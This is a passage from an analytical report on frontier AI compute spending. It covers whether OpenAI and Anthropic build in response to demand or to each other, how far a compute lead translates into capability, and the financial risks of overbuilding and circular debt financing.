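| 2024 | $6bn | 0.6 GW | $10bn |
| 2025 | $20bn | 1.9 GW | $10.5bn |

The 30 GW target fits the same pattern. Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI expected about $280 billion of revenue in 2030, or $9.3 billion per gigawatt. A company that only wanted enough compute to meet its own sales forecast would therefore choose a target of about this size, even if it ignored its rivals.

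This evidence is useful but has two weaknesses. OpenAI may have been selling all the service its chips could provide, in which case compute was driving revenue as much as the reverse. It may also have set its revenue forecast with the 30 GW already in mind, because investors would want to know how it could pay for them.

Anthropic has a stronger case that it is responding to demand, because its sales rose faster than anyone could add data centres. The number of businesses spending more than $1 million a year with it rose from 500 to 1,000 in under two months. Its annualised revenue reached $47 billion in May, according to Fortune (2026). The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race* that this figure had passed $65 billion by September, compared with more than $40 billion for OpenAI in July, though he warns that the two companies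 count revenue differently.

At OpenAI's ratio of $10 billion of revenue per gigawatt, $65 billion would require about 6.5 GW. OpenAI had estimated that Anthropic would have only 3 to 4 GW at the end of 2026. If all of Anthropic's recent deals came through, it would have roughly 16 GW, enough to support about $160 billion of revenue, or two and a half times the September figure of $65 billion. Anthropic's revenue had grown sevenfold since the end of 2025, so even much slower growth could use up that capacity within a year or two. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI has far more free users and may need more compute per dollar of revenue.

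The timing of Anthropic's contracts also suggests that it was responding to demand. Of the 14.8 GW it contracted between October 2025 and September 2026, about 11 GW came in April or later, after demand for Claude Code, its programming tool, had taken off. By then Anthropic was limiting how much customers could use its products and charging its heaviest business users more. Some customer complaints had other causes. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic traced a decline in Claude Code's performance to three engineering mistakes, although many users suspected a shortage of compute. Still, a company that is restricting paying customers has an obvious reason to buy more compute, whatever its rivals are doing.

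The hyperscalers' reports of unfilled orders are harder to interpret, because some of those orders come from the frontier developers. If Anthropic had signed its cloud contracts out of fear of OpenAI, the cloud companies would still record them as customer demand. But Epoch AI estimates that frontier developers use about half of the world's AI compute or less, so much of the hyperscalers' spending must serve their own products and other customers.

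### Where rivalry and demand overlap

Demand for each developer's products depends partly on how much compute its rivals have. According to Asplund's *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle*, demand for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model led to slower service and tighter usage limits, and some programmers went back to OpenAI. OpenAI had new capacity ready for them. Codex, its programming tool, grew from two million to three million weekly users in just under a month that spring.

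If OpenAI had been just as short of chips, most of those programmers would have had to wait or put up with the limits. Because OpenAI had spare capacity, they could switch, so the shortage cost Anthropic more revenue. That gives Anthropic a reason to build more when it expects OpenAI to build more, even if the total number of customers stays the same. In the pair of equations for an arms race, b would be above zero, even though an executive at either company could truthfully say the purchase was meant to meet customer demand.

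The strength of this effect depends on how easily customers can switch and whether the rival has spare capacity. Programmers can change tools in an afternoon, so b may be higher now that coding makes up so much of the business. The servers a rival can switch on next month should matter more than its plan for 2030.

OpenAI offers a partial test of what happens when demand falls short of a developer's targets. It missed its goal of one billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025, reaching about 900 million in February, and then missed several monthly revenue targets, according to Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI is ‘strongly positioned,’ says Wedbush’s Dan Ives*. If demand drove its plans, OpenAI should have cut back, and to some extent it did. It lowered its spending total, paused the British project and left another in Norway, and an expansion of its Abilene site did not go ahead.

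Yet OpenAI kept its 30 GW target and signed for more than 3 GW during the same period. By summer its revenue was growing quickly again, and it raised its spending forecast to about $750 billion. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, describes the increase as an attempt to give OpenAI's models an edge while companies were competing hard for compute. The recovery in sales would explain the increase equally well. The contracts OpenAI signed during the weak months are harder to explain by demand alone, and money from suppliers may explain some of them.

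### Suppliers who back both sides

About 2 GW of the 3 GW came from Amazon, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026) noted that Amazon had recently announced it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Within weeks, Amazon also agreed to put $5 billion into Anthropic, with up to $20 billion to follow, on top of the $8 billion it had already invested. Amazon gains customers for its Trainium chips in both cases, so it doesn't need to know which company will win.

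The amounts suggest that this money matters more to OpenAI. Amazon's new investment in Anthropic, which could reach $25 billion, would cover at most a quarter of what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon, leaving customers and other investors to pay for the rest. Amazon's $50 billion and Nvidia's $30 billion investments in OpenAI together made up about two-thirds of its $122 billion round and exceeded what it expected to spend on compute in all of 2026.

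A developer may lower its spending plans when a supplier offers it less money. Nvidia had proposed investing $100 billion in OpenAI but settled for a $30 billion stake in early 2026, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). OpenAI lowered its spending total at about the same time. We would expect this if supplier finance limits OpenAI's plans, but OpenAI had also just missed its sales targets, and it kept its 30 GW goal.

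Supplier finance therefore explains well how a company with large losses can sign such contracts, and why two competitors can expand at once. It explains less about why they want the compute, because a developer that expected no use for a gigawatt would lose money on it even if the supplier paid a quarter of the bill.

### Companies that did not keep up

Anthropic's caution cost it money in 2026, but it could afford the mistake. If SemiAnalysis is right about the premium in the SpaceX deal, Anthropic pays roughly $10 billion a year more than it would have at ordinary prices. That money would have paid for about 1.2 GW of idle capacity. If matching OpenAI would have left Anthropic with more idle capacity than that, waiting was cheaper. This comparison excludes the customers Anthropic lost to outages and usage limits, whose value is unknown.

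Anthropic also kept most of the $141 billion it had raised by October 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. It had overtaken OpenAI in revenue with less compute, which suggests that a developer can survive without matching its rival's capacity. But Anthropic may have been lucky that SpaceX had a large data centre to rent out.

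Microsoft slowed its expansion in early 2025. Analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that over about six months it had abandoned projects in the United States and Europe that would have used some 2 GW. They thought it did so mainly because it had decided not to supply more compute for training OpenAI's models. Microsoft kept its $80 billion budget for the fiscal year, so it was choosing among projects rather than cutting its overall spending.

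When Microsoft pulled back, Google took over some of the capacity abroad and Meta took some in the United States, according to TD Cowen. In an arms race, they should have relaxed a little, but they behaved like companies that already wanted more space. This was not a clean test, however, because OpenAI took its business to Oracle and other suppliers, so Google and Meta had no reason to expect it to be weaker just because Microsoft was less involved.

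Microsoft avoided tying even more of its data centres to one customer, a risk that Oracle took on instead. As a result, Microsoft ran short of capacity. In October 2025 Amy Hood told investors that the shortage would last until at least the middle of 2026, and the company turned to smaller cloud firms to fill part of the gap. A year later its Azure cloud business was growing at 48 percent, so Microsoft seems to have lost some sales because of the pause but suffered no lasting damage.

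Apple never tried to match its rivals' spending. It spent about $13 billion on all property and equipment in its 2025 fiscal year, less than a quarter of what Meta planned to spend that year. It delayed a promised upgrade to its assistant, Siri, and in January 2026 it announced that Google's Gemini models would help power the new version. Bloomberg had earlier reported a price of about $1 billion a year. Apple saved tens of billions of dollars, but it now depends on its main competitor in phone software for an important feature.

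Apple earns most of its money from devices, and it can buy a model much as it buys memory chips. OpenAI and Anthropic could not do the same because they sell models. Apple's restraint therefore shows that a technology company can ignore other companies' targets if its sales don't depend on having a leading model, but it is little evidence of what would happen to a frontier developer that tried it.

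OpenAI's competitors did not cut back in response to its reduction of its $1.4 trillion target in February 2026. If they had been building mainly to match that target, some of them would probably have reconsidered. However, they may have kept building because OpenAI still wanted 30 GW of capacity.

### What it would take to measure the response

No published study appears to give a causal estimate for AI developers. Comparing their capacities over time would not provide one. Suppose two developers ignore each other, and rising demand takes each from 5 GW to 10 GW. Every gigawatt one adds then coincides with a gigawatt added by the other, so a simple regression would put b at one when its true value is zero.

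Economists have found ways around this problem in other industries. Bustamante and Frésard (2021), in *Does Firm Investment Respond to Peers' Investment?*, studied American companies that compete in the same product markets. They needed changes in a competitor's investment that were unrelated to the market it shared with the company under study, so they used the spread of knowledge between nearby companies, which can lead a competitor to invest more for purely local reasons.

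"Does Firm Investment Respond to Peers' Investment?" found that companies invest more when their competitors do, and that the effect is stronger in concentrated markets and among smaller companies with less precise information. The paper's explanation is that managers who are unsure about demand learn from what others build. Frontier AI is a concentrated market with very uncertain demand, so these results make it more likely that developers respond to rivals' investment by investing more themselves, at least somewhat. But the results describe ordinary corporate investment, and few of the companies studied were placing orders several times their annual revenue.

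For AI, the closest equivalent would be refused permits and late grid connections, which hold back one developer for reasons unrelated to demand. A researcher could collect these events and compare rivals' new contracts before and after each one, controlling for each company's sales. If b is one half, a developer whose rival loses 1 GW should cut its own plans by about 0.5 GW.

A chip shortage would distort the result, because a cancelled site frees its chips for other buyers. Rivals might then buy more even if they would otherwise have slowed down, and the estimate of b would be too low. Setbacks that destroy or tie up equipment would avoid this problem, but they are rare. Refused permits for sites several years away would also help, since the developer would not yet have ordered the chips.

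The main obstacle is poor data. Epoch AI's range for Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 is 0.9 GW wide, nearly twice the half-gigawatt response the study would need to detect. The public record also shows when companies announced their contracts, but a researcher would need to know when they decided to seek them. The companies' board papers and correspondence with suppliers would contain those dates, and perhaps the reasons.

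## Does more compute give a developer a lasting lead?

A developer with three times its rival's compute is probably five to seven months ahead if the two use equally good methods. It stays ahead only while it keeps outspending the rival, and a rival with better methods can cancel the advantage. The case for matching a rival's compute target is therefore fairly weak at present, although AI systems that do research could strengthen it.

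A lead can mean a better model, faster research or more capacity to serve customers. Training a better model takes a large block of chips for a limited time. Research takes chips for many smaller experiments, and serving customers takes more chips with each new customer.

### Serving customers

Compute most directly affects how well a developer can serve its customers. When Anthropic ran short in spring 2026, it had to limit customers' use and lost some programmers to OpenAI. Chips were scarce across the industry, and Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen about 30 percent during the year.

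Even so, the company with more capacity did not end up with more revenue.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity, end of 2025 | 1.9 GW | About 1.4 GW |
| Annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $20bn | $9bn |
| Revenue per GW, end of 2025 | $10.5bn | $6.4bn |
| Annualised revenue, summer 2026 | Over $40bn (July) | Over $65bn (September) |
| Forecasts of capacity, end of 2026 | 5–6 GW | 3–4 GW (OpenAI's estimate) or 5–6 GW |

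Anthropic may have caught up in capacity too, because some forecasters cited by Epoch AI expect the two companies to end 2026 with equal capacity. But more chips explain only part of its revenue growth. Even if Anthropic already had 6 GW in September, it was earning about $11 billion per gigawatt, two-thirds more than nine months earlier. One source attributes the surge in demand to two products, Claude Code and Cowork. Although capacity limits how much a developer can sell, the quality of its products determines what customers will pay for each gigawatt's output.

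A lead in capacity is also easy to lose, because a rival can rent chips that are already running, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1.

### How much compute a leading model takes

More compute should also produce better models, because a developer can train a larger model or train it for longer. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks better algorithms have contributed more than compute in recent years. He disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

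His colleague Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). McCandlish added that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their figures. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the total includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. A reply there points out that Anthropic said only "most", so its largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

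Training runs of this size are small compared with the compute Anthropic has. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might get 40 percent of that in practice. Epoch AI's central estimate is that Anthropic had the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025. If they had all worked on one model, the training would have taken:

10²⁶ ÷ (1.19 million × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 210,000 seconds, or about two and a half days

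Even a model that needed ten times as many operations would have taken less than a month to train. A rival that knew how could therefore train a model like most of the 2026 Claudes with a small fraction of Anthropic's compute. Anthropic needs the rest to serve customers and to learn by experiment how to train such models.

In May, Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) had put more weight on compute itself, attributing most of the historical gains in AI capability to using more of it. The paper covered a longer period than Kaplan's post, so both can be right. Anthropic wrote the paper to argue for tighter limits on chip sales to China, whereas McCandlish used the new figures to argue that regulators shouldn't rely only on the size of a training run.

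### What a threefold advantage is worth

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute a developer needs for the same result when its methods improve. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains the usual calculation with invented numbers. Suppose a company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and would have needed 10²⁶ to train an equally capable model with its 2025 methods. Its efficiency has improved by a factor of 10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3.

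Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years. A developer with a third of the leader's compute can match today's leading model once methods have improved threefold, which takes:

12 × ln 3 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 7.4 months

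If the rival's own compute also triples every year, it needs only 4.6 months. The leader will have advanced by then too, so the rival will still be the same number of months behind. To double its lead, the leader would need nine times the rival's compute instead of three.

A difference in methods adds to this lead or subtracts from it. The table holds both developers' compute fixed.

| Rival's methods | Result for a developer with three times the compute |
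|---|---|
| 6 months behind | Leads by about 13 months |
| Equal | Leads by about 7 months |
| 3 months ahead | Leads by about 4 months |
| 12 months ahead | Trails by about 5 months |

On the same assumptions, OpenAI's compute advantage over Anthropic at the end of 2025 gave it a lead of about two months. OpenAI forecasts about 12 GW for itself and 7 to 8 GW for Anthropic in 2027, which would put OpenAI about three months ahead. Modestly better methods would be enough for Anthropic to reverse either lead.

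These results depend heavily on the sixfold estimate, and other evidence suggests slower progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a threefold compute advantage would equal 21 months of efficiency gains.

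The true figure for frontier developers is probably much closer to Ho's. Patel and Han tested only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, so they left out reinforcement learning. They also used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, so they missed most of the benefit of methods that work best on large runs. Davidson gives the example of mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each piece of text. In his invented numbers, it makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient.

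Methods like this give a developer with more compute an extra advantage, because a smaller rival gains less from the same idea. The effect is probably modest between competitors whose compute differs by a factor of three. When Davidson recalculates his example with the new methods running at the previous year's scale, which is a third of the size, the gain falls from 3.3 to 2.5.

### Where recent leads came from

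New methods have changed who leads at least twice since 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The best score on Epoch AI's own capability index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If the scales match, the 22-point difference equals about 19 months of progress at that rate. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, but OpenAI gained by finding a better use for its chips.

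The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist traced what happened next in a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of comments begun in 2024. OpenAI's rate of progress on the index roughly doubled in 2024, which put it in front. Anthropic's rate didn't change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled, and Anthropic then took the lead. Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI when its faster progress began.

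Google owns more AI compute than any other company, but in May 2026 Epoch AI thought Google DeepMind was behind both OpenAI and Anthropic in agentic coding, where a model programs largely by itself. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model later scored above the company's usual trend. DeepMind itself credited more compute and more organisational investment, but didn't separate their effects.

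### When AI does the research

Compute may matter more to the speed of research than to any single model, because researchers have to train models to find out whether their ideas work. *2028* argues that an advantage in compute therefore compounds. A developer with more chips can run more experiments, so it finds more improvements and builds better models, which then help with the next round of research. If that is right, a threefold compute advantage would produce a lead that keeps growing.

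So far, the need to run experiments has slowed this cycle. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools make engineering work 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, and faster engineers still need compute for experiments.

AI that chooses experiments well could ease the shortage of compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them, so the test measured research judgement more than programming skill. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to attempt the tasks. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best human attempt on each task, and efficiency on this measure has doubled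 about every three months since December 2025.

If results like these carry over to frontier research, the developer with the best AI researcher gains more than the one with the most chips. At a doubling every three months, a developer with a third of its rival's experimental compute could make up the difference if its AI were about five months ahead at choosing experiments. But compute could later become more important again, because once every developer has good AI researchers, the number of experiments each can run will depend mainly on its chips, which also have to run the researchers. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes that compute prices may already be rising, as one would expect if algorithms were improving faster than the supply of chips. This is weak evidence, since growing sales to customers would also raise prices.

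Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work.

OpenAI's pretraining results may be an early sign that research has sped up. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, decided to publish them even though they would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports loss as log-perplexity, for which lower is better. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a later model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics scored about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, GPT-4's uncertainty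 about each next piece of text was equivalent to choosing among about 2.5 equally likely options, and the later model's to choosing among about 2.1.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed pretraining loss for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown, because each further reduction takes a larger multiple of compute.

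AI-assisted research could explain the change, but so could ordinary work that produced results late. gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of human research at once and used compute it already had. The earlier data fit this account. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's compute grew about seventeenfold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, but the extra chips did little for pretraining until OpenAI knew how to use them.

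The acceleration could also be partly a measurement error. OpenAI tested the models on a small sample of its own code. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that this produced the shape of the curve, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

Evidence from the other developers is mixed. According to AP (2026), METR concluded in November that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic simply got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily settle the matter. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, but a month later one of its leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that AI's help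 in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

### How followers keep up

Anthropic told METR that it removed the evidence because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that rivals could quickly use its methods. Followers can learn those methods in several ways. Patel and Han's 44-fold gain came entirely from methods and data that anyone could download.

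Chinese developers are the main test of how far a follower can get with less compute. *2028* cites an analysis that Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Yet Anthropic says the best American models are "at least several months" ahead. *2028* also cites an estimate that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its export controls. If methods improve sixfold a year, an 11-fold advantage in compute gives a lead of 10 to 16 months, depending on how fast compute grows. Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible.

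Distillation may explain part of how Chinese companies stay close. A follower sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which saves it some of the research behind those answers. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is a common technique and isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

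Sources disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap between American and Chinese models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials have defended it as standard practice. Anthropic credits Chinese labs' talent and their ways around export controls as well as distillation, but the company has a strong interest in the answer because it sells the models they copy and wants tighter controls.

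Data on open-weight models suggest that distillation could matter a good deal. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* finds that these models still improve about half as fast as usual when pretraining loss stays the same. Roughly half of their progress therefore comes from later training, where training on a stronger model's answers is especially useful. But developers can make the same gains with their own reinforcement learning, and Ivanov's figure doesn't separate the two.

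A follower can't distil a model that it can't use. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Anthropic has three unreleased models, dating from August, September and November, and that the newest is well ahead of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. Anthropic can use these models in its own research without letting competitors learn from their answers. But it can't sell access to them while keeping them private, so revenue from its older models has to pay for its compute.

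## Does the race lead to overbuilding, and who bears the cost?

Companies have to recover the cost of contracts that run for as long as 20 years from a compute lead worth a few months. Competition probably pushes them to build more than would be most profitable for them as a group. How much more depends on what customers will eventually pay for AI, which nobody knows yet. If demand is lower than expected, shareholders, suppliers and lenders will take most of the loss. People who buy electricity or live near new power plants bear some of the cost even if AI succeeds.

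### Why rivals build more than pays

*The AI investment race* (2026), by Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, models how competition leads AI companies to overinvest. Companies in his model compete for a few dominant positions. A company that builds more compute can expect a larger share of future revenue, but part of that gain is revenue taken from rivals, which adds nothing to the industry's total. Because each company counts that part as a gain, it keeps investing past the point where another dollar of compute adds a dollar to the industry's revenue.

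A simpler example with invented numbers shows how far this can go. Suppose that total AI revenue, in billions of dollars, depends on the industry's total spending on compute, K:

R = 40·√K

A single owner of the whole industry would stop spending at $400 billion, where an extra dollar brings in one more dollar of revenue. If five equal companies instead divide the revenue in proportion to what each has spent, they stop at a combined $1,296 billion. The last dollar then adds 56 cents to the industry's revenue, but the company that spends it collects a full dollar because it takes 44 cents from the other four.

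| | One owner | Five rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $400bn | $1,296bn |
| Revenue if AI delivers | $800bn | $1,440bn |
| Profit if AI delivers | $400bn | $144bn |
| Revenue if AI is half as productive | $400bn | $720bn |
| Profit if AI is half as productive | $0 | −$576bn |

The five rivals spend more than three times as much as the single owner and make about a third of the profit. They would also lose much more if AI falls short of expectations after they have spent the money.

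Rungcharoenkitkul based the numbers in his model on company accounts and disclosed deals. In his conservative baseline, companies invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount. The figure rises to about three times if demand is less elastic. When customers buy little more as prices fall, extra compute mostly pushes prices down, so more of what each company earns comes at its rivals' expense.

BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026), a chapter of its annual report, uses the same model to compare two outcomes for total spending of $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion between 2025 and 2030. In one, companies earn all the revenue they expected from AI. In the other, AI is half as productive and investors withdraw some of their financing. The industry's surplus shrinks as spending rises, and in the bad outcome it can turn negative.

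The surplus in these scenarios is revenue minus capital spending and debt payments. When competition makes AI cheaper, part of the industry's loss is a gain for its customers, which the surplus excludes. It also excludes pollution and other costs to outsiders.

### How debt spreads the damage

Debt makes the damage worse if demand falls short of expectations. A company that cannot meet its payments has to sell assets, and AI chips are so specialised that the likely buyers are other AI companies, which will probably be short of money at the same time. Falling prices then reduce the value of the chips that other borrowers have pledged as collateral, which can force more sales. In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, losses from these fire sales grow with debt. A rush to commit early also makes a bust more likely, because companies give up the chance to wait and see how much customers want.

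Hyperscalers used to pay for most AI construction from their cash flow. Oracle, then Meta and now Google have turned to borrowing, according to *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* by Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), who expect AI debt to exceed $7 trillion by 2029. The five largest spenders have added about $350 billion of debt in five years, according to PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust*. That is less than half of what they will invest in 2026 alone, so the amount is not alarming in itself. Borrowing that does not appear on their balance sheets is harder to judge. Morgan Stanley's analysts, quoted in Semafor's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion backstop for OpenAI data center* (2026), warn that investors can no longer easily tell how much these companies might owe in total.

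Rungcharoenkitkul also analyses how one company's failure could spread to others through financial ties. Suppose a developer owes a cloud firm $30 billion and pays only $10 billion. If the cloud firm has $15 billion of its own capital, the $20 billion loss wipes out that capital and leaves the firm's lenders $5 billion short. Those lenders may then refuse to refinance another cloud firm that never dealt with the developer.

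He finds that failures spread more easily when the network is concentrated, and AI finance is very concentrated. IEEE ComSoc's *AI Debt Wave Implications* reports that the investment firm Ares looked at more than 100 digital infrastructure financings from a single year and traced the risk in all of them to eight companies: Meta, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. A lender with 20 of these loans is therefore much less diversified than it looks.

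### What the spending says about productivity

The same spending could also mean that companies expect AI to be enormously productive. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) try to work out how productive it would have to be, assuming that companies invest only as long as the last dollar breaks even.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022, before the boom. If their equipment loses 25 percent of its value each year, that was just enough to maintain $620 billion worth of equipment. From 2024 to 2027 the five will invest about $2.45 trillion, including an estimated $1.09 trillion in 2027.

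In the model, the amount of equipment worth owning rises in proportion to productivity. If productivity rises by a factor of m, the companies have to replace one year's wear on the old stock, expand the stock to m times its size, and then replace three years' wear on the larger stock:

2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × m)

This gives m ≈ 2.7, so the AI sector has to become about 2.7 times as productive for the investment to break even. Wachter and Wachter then allow for two more jumps of the same size, in 2029 and 2030, each with a 50 percent chance. Depending on how many happen, the American economy grows by an extra 5 to 58 percentage points by 2030.

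The calculation shows what managers would have to believe, and Wachter and Wachter accept that the managers could be wrong. They also accept that a winner-take-all race could raise investment above the level that productivity alone would justify. To test this, they repeat the calculation as if each company expected to be the only survivor. The implied gains are still large, from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. But this doesn't really answer the objection, because a company hoping to take its rivals' customers would invest heavily even if it expected no improvement in the technology.

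Combining the two papers gives a rough estimate of the productivity gain companies expect. If they are investing 1.5 times the efficient amount, as in Rungcharoenkitkul's baseline, only two-thirds of the $2,452 billion reflects expected productivity, and the formula gives a gain of 1.9 times instead of 2.7. If they are investing three times the efficient amount, the gain is 1.2 times. The race could therefore account for a large part of the spending, but under the baseline, companies would still have to expect productivity to nearly double.

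The next two years should help show which explanation is right. On Wachter and Wachter's figures, the AI sector's annual output has to rise from about $870 billion before the boom to about $2.3 trillion by the end of 2027. If companies have not overbuilt, revenue from customers outside the AI industry will keep up with the cost of the new capacity, and most of the large companies will benefit. If they have overbuilt, revenue per gigawatt will fall across the industry as sites open, and one company's gains will mostly be another's losses. A fall in the price of computing would not by itself show overbuilding, because better chips lower the price anyway.

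The evidence so far suggests that demand is strong. Rental prices for chips rose about 30 percent in early 2026, and OpenAI's revenue kept growing even as it lost market share to Anthropic. But a shortage can cause overbuilding. BIS warns that companies may sign long contracts to secure scarce capacity and then be stuck with them if demand falls short.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 illustrates these risks for a single company. Forlini reports that in the second quarter it had $11.6 billion of revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute, so revenue was a little over twice compute spending. The $5.6 billion may omit some compute costs, because Kahn's figures for the first half of the year add up to $12.1 billion. If both covered the same costs, compute spending would have fallen from $6.5 billion in the first quarter to $5.6 billion in the second,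 which is unlikely for a company growing so quickly.

In the third quarter, Anthropic had nearly $17 billion of revenue and spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, so it earned about $1.70 for each dollar of that spending. Different definitions may explain part of the drop in this ratio.

Published totals for Anthropic's future payments range from $276 billion to $901 billion, mainly because they count different things.

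| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $276.2bn | Payments owed to Google, Amazon and Microsoft even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity |
| $321.4bn | Leases signed by the end of June that had not yet started |
| At least $475bn | Cloud purchases, as counted by Kahn |
| $542–567bn | $417bn for capacity starting in 2026–27, plus $125–150bn for capacity starting in 2028–31, as counted by Forlini |
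| Up to $750bn | Kahn's cloud purchases plus leases on chips |
| $788–813bn | Forlini's total plus the SpaceX deals ($120.5bn) and Anthropic's leases for its own data centres ($125.2bn) |
| $900.9bn | All purchase and lease obligations in the amended filing two weeks later |

The total of about $800 billion may double-count some of the SpaceX deals or leases, which the $417 billion could already include. The remaining gap to $900.9 billion could come from later deals, other kinds of purchases, or interest, which the $125.2 billion excludes. The $417 billion is almost certainly a sum of many contracts, though Forlini describes it as one deal signed on 31 December 2025. It covers several providers and terms of one to 20 years, and that same month Anthropic was planning to spend only $180 billion through 2029.

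The SpaceX deals have grown especially fast, from about $45 billion for Colossus 1 in May to as much as $120.5 billion by October.

The dates of the payments matter more than the total. Anthropic expects to pay $70.7 billion in the first year, then an average of about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. Its annualised revenue in September was a little over $65 billion, so revenue has to grow by about 80 percent to cover these later payments, before salaries and other costs. This is quite achievable, because Anthropic has recently grown much faster than that, but most of the payments will continue even if growth stops.

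### A circular deal, step by step

In circular financing, a supplier helps a customer pay for the supplier's own products. Nvidia's part in OpenAI's Ohio campus is a good example. The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* and Rooprai and Bautzer's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* describe the terms the companies announced in August 2026.

1. SB Energy, the SoftBank subsidiary, builds and owns the campus. OpenAI and SoftBank had invested $1 billion in it some months earlier.
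2. OpenAI signs a 20-year lease, but it has no credit rating strong enough for lenders to rely on its rent alone.
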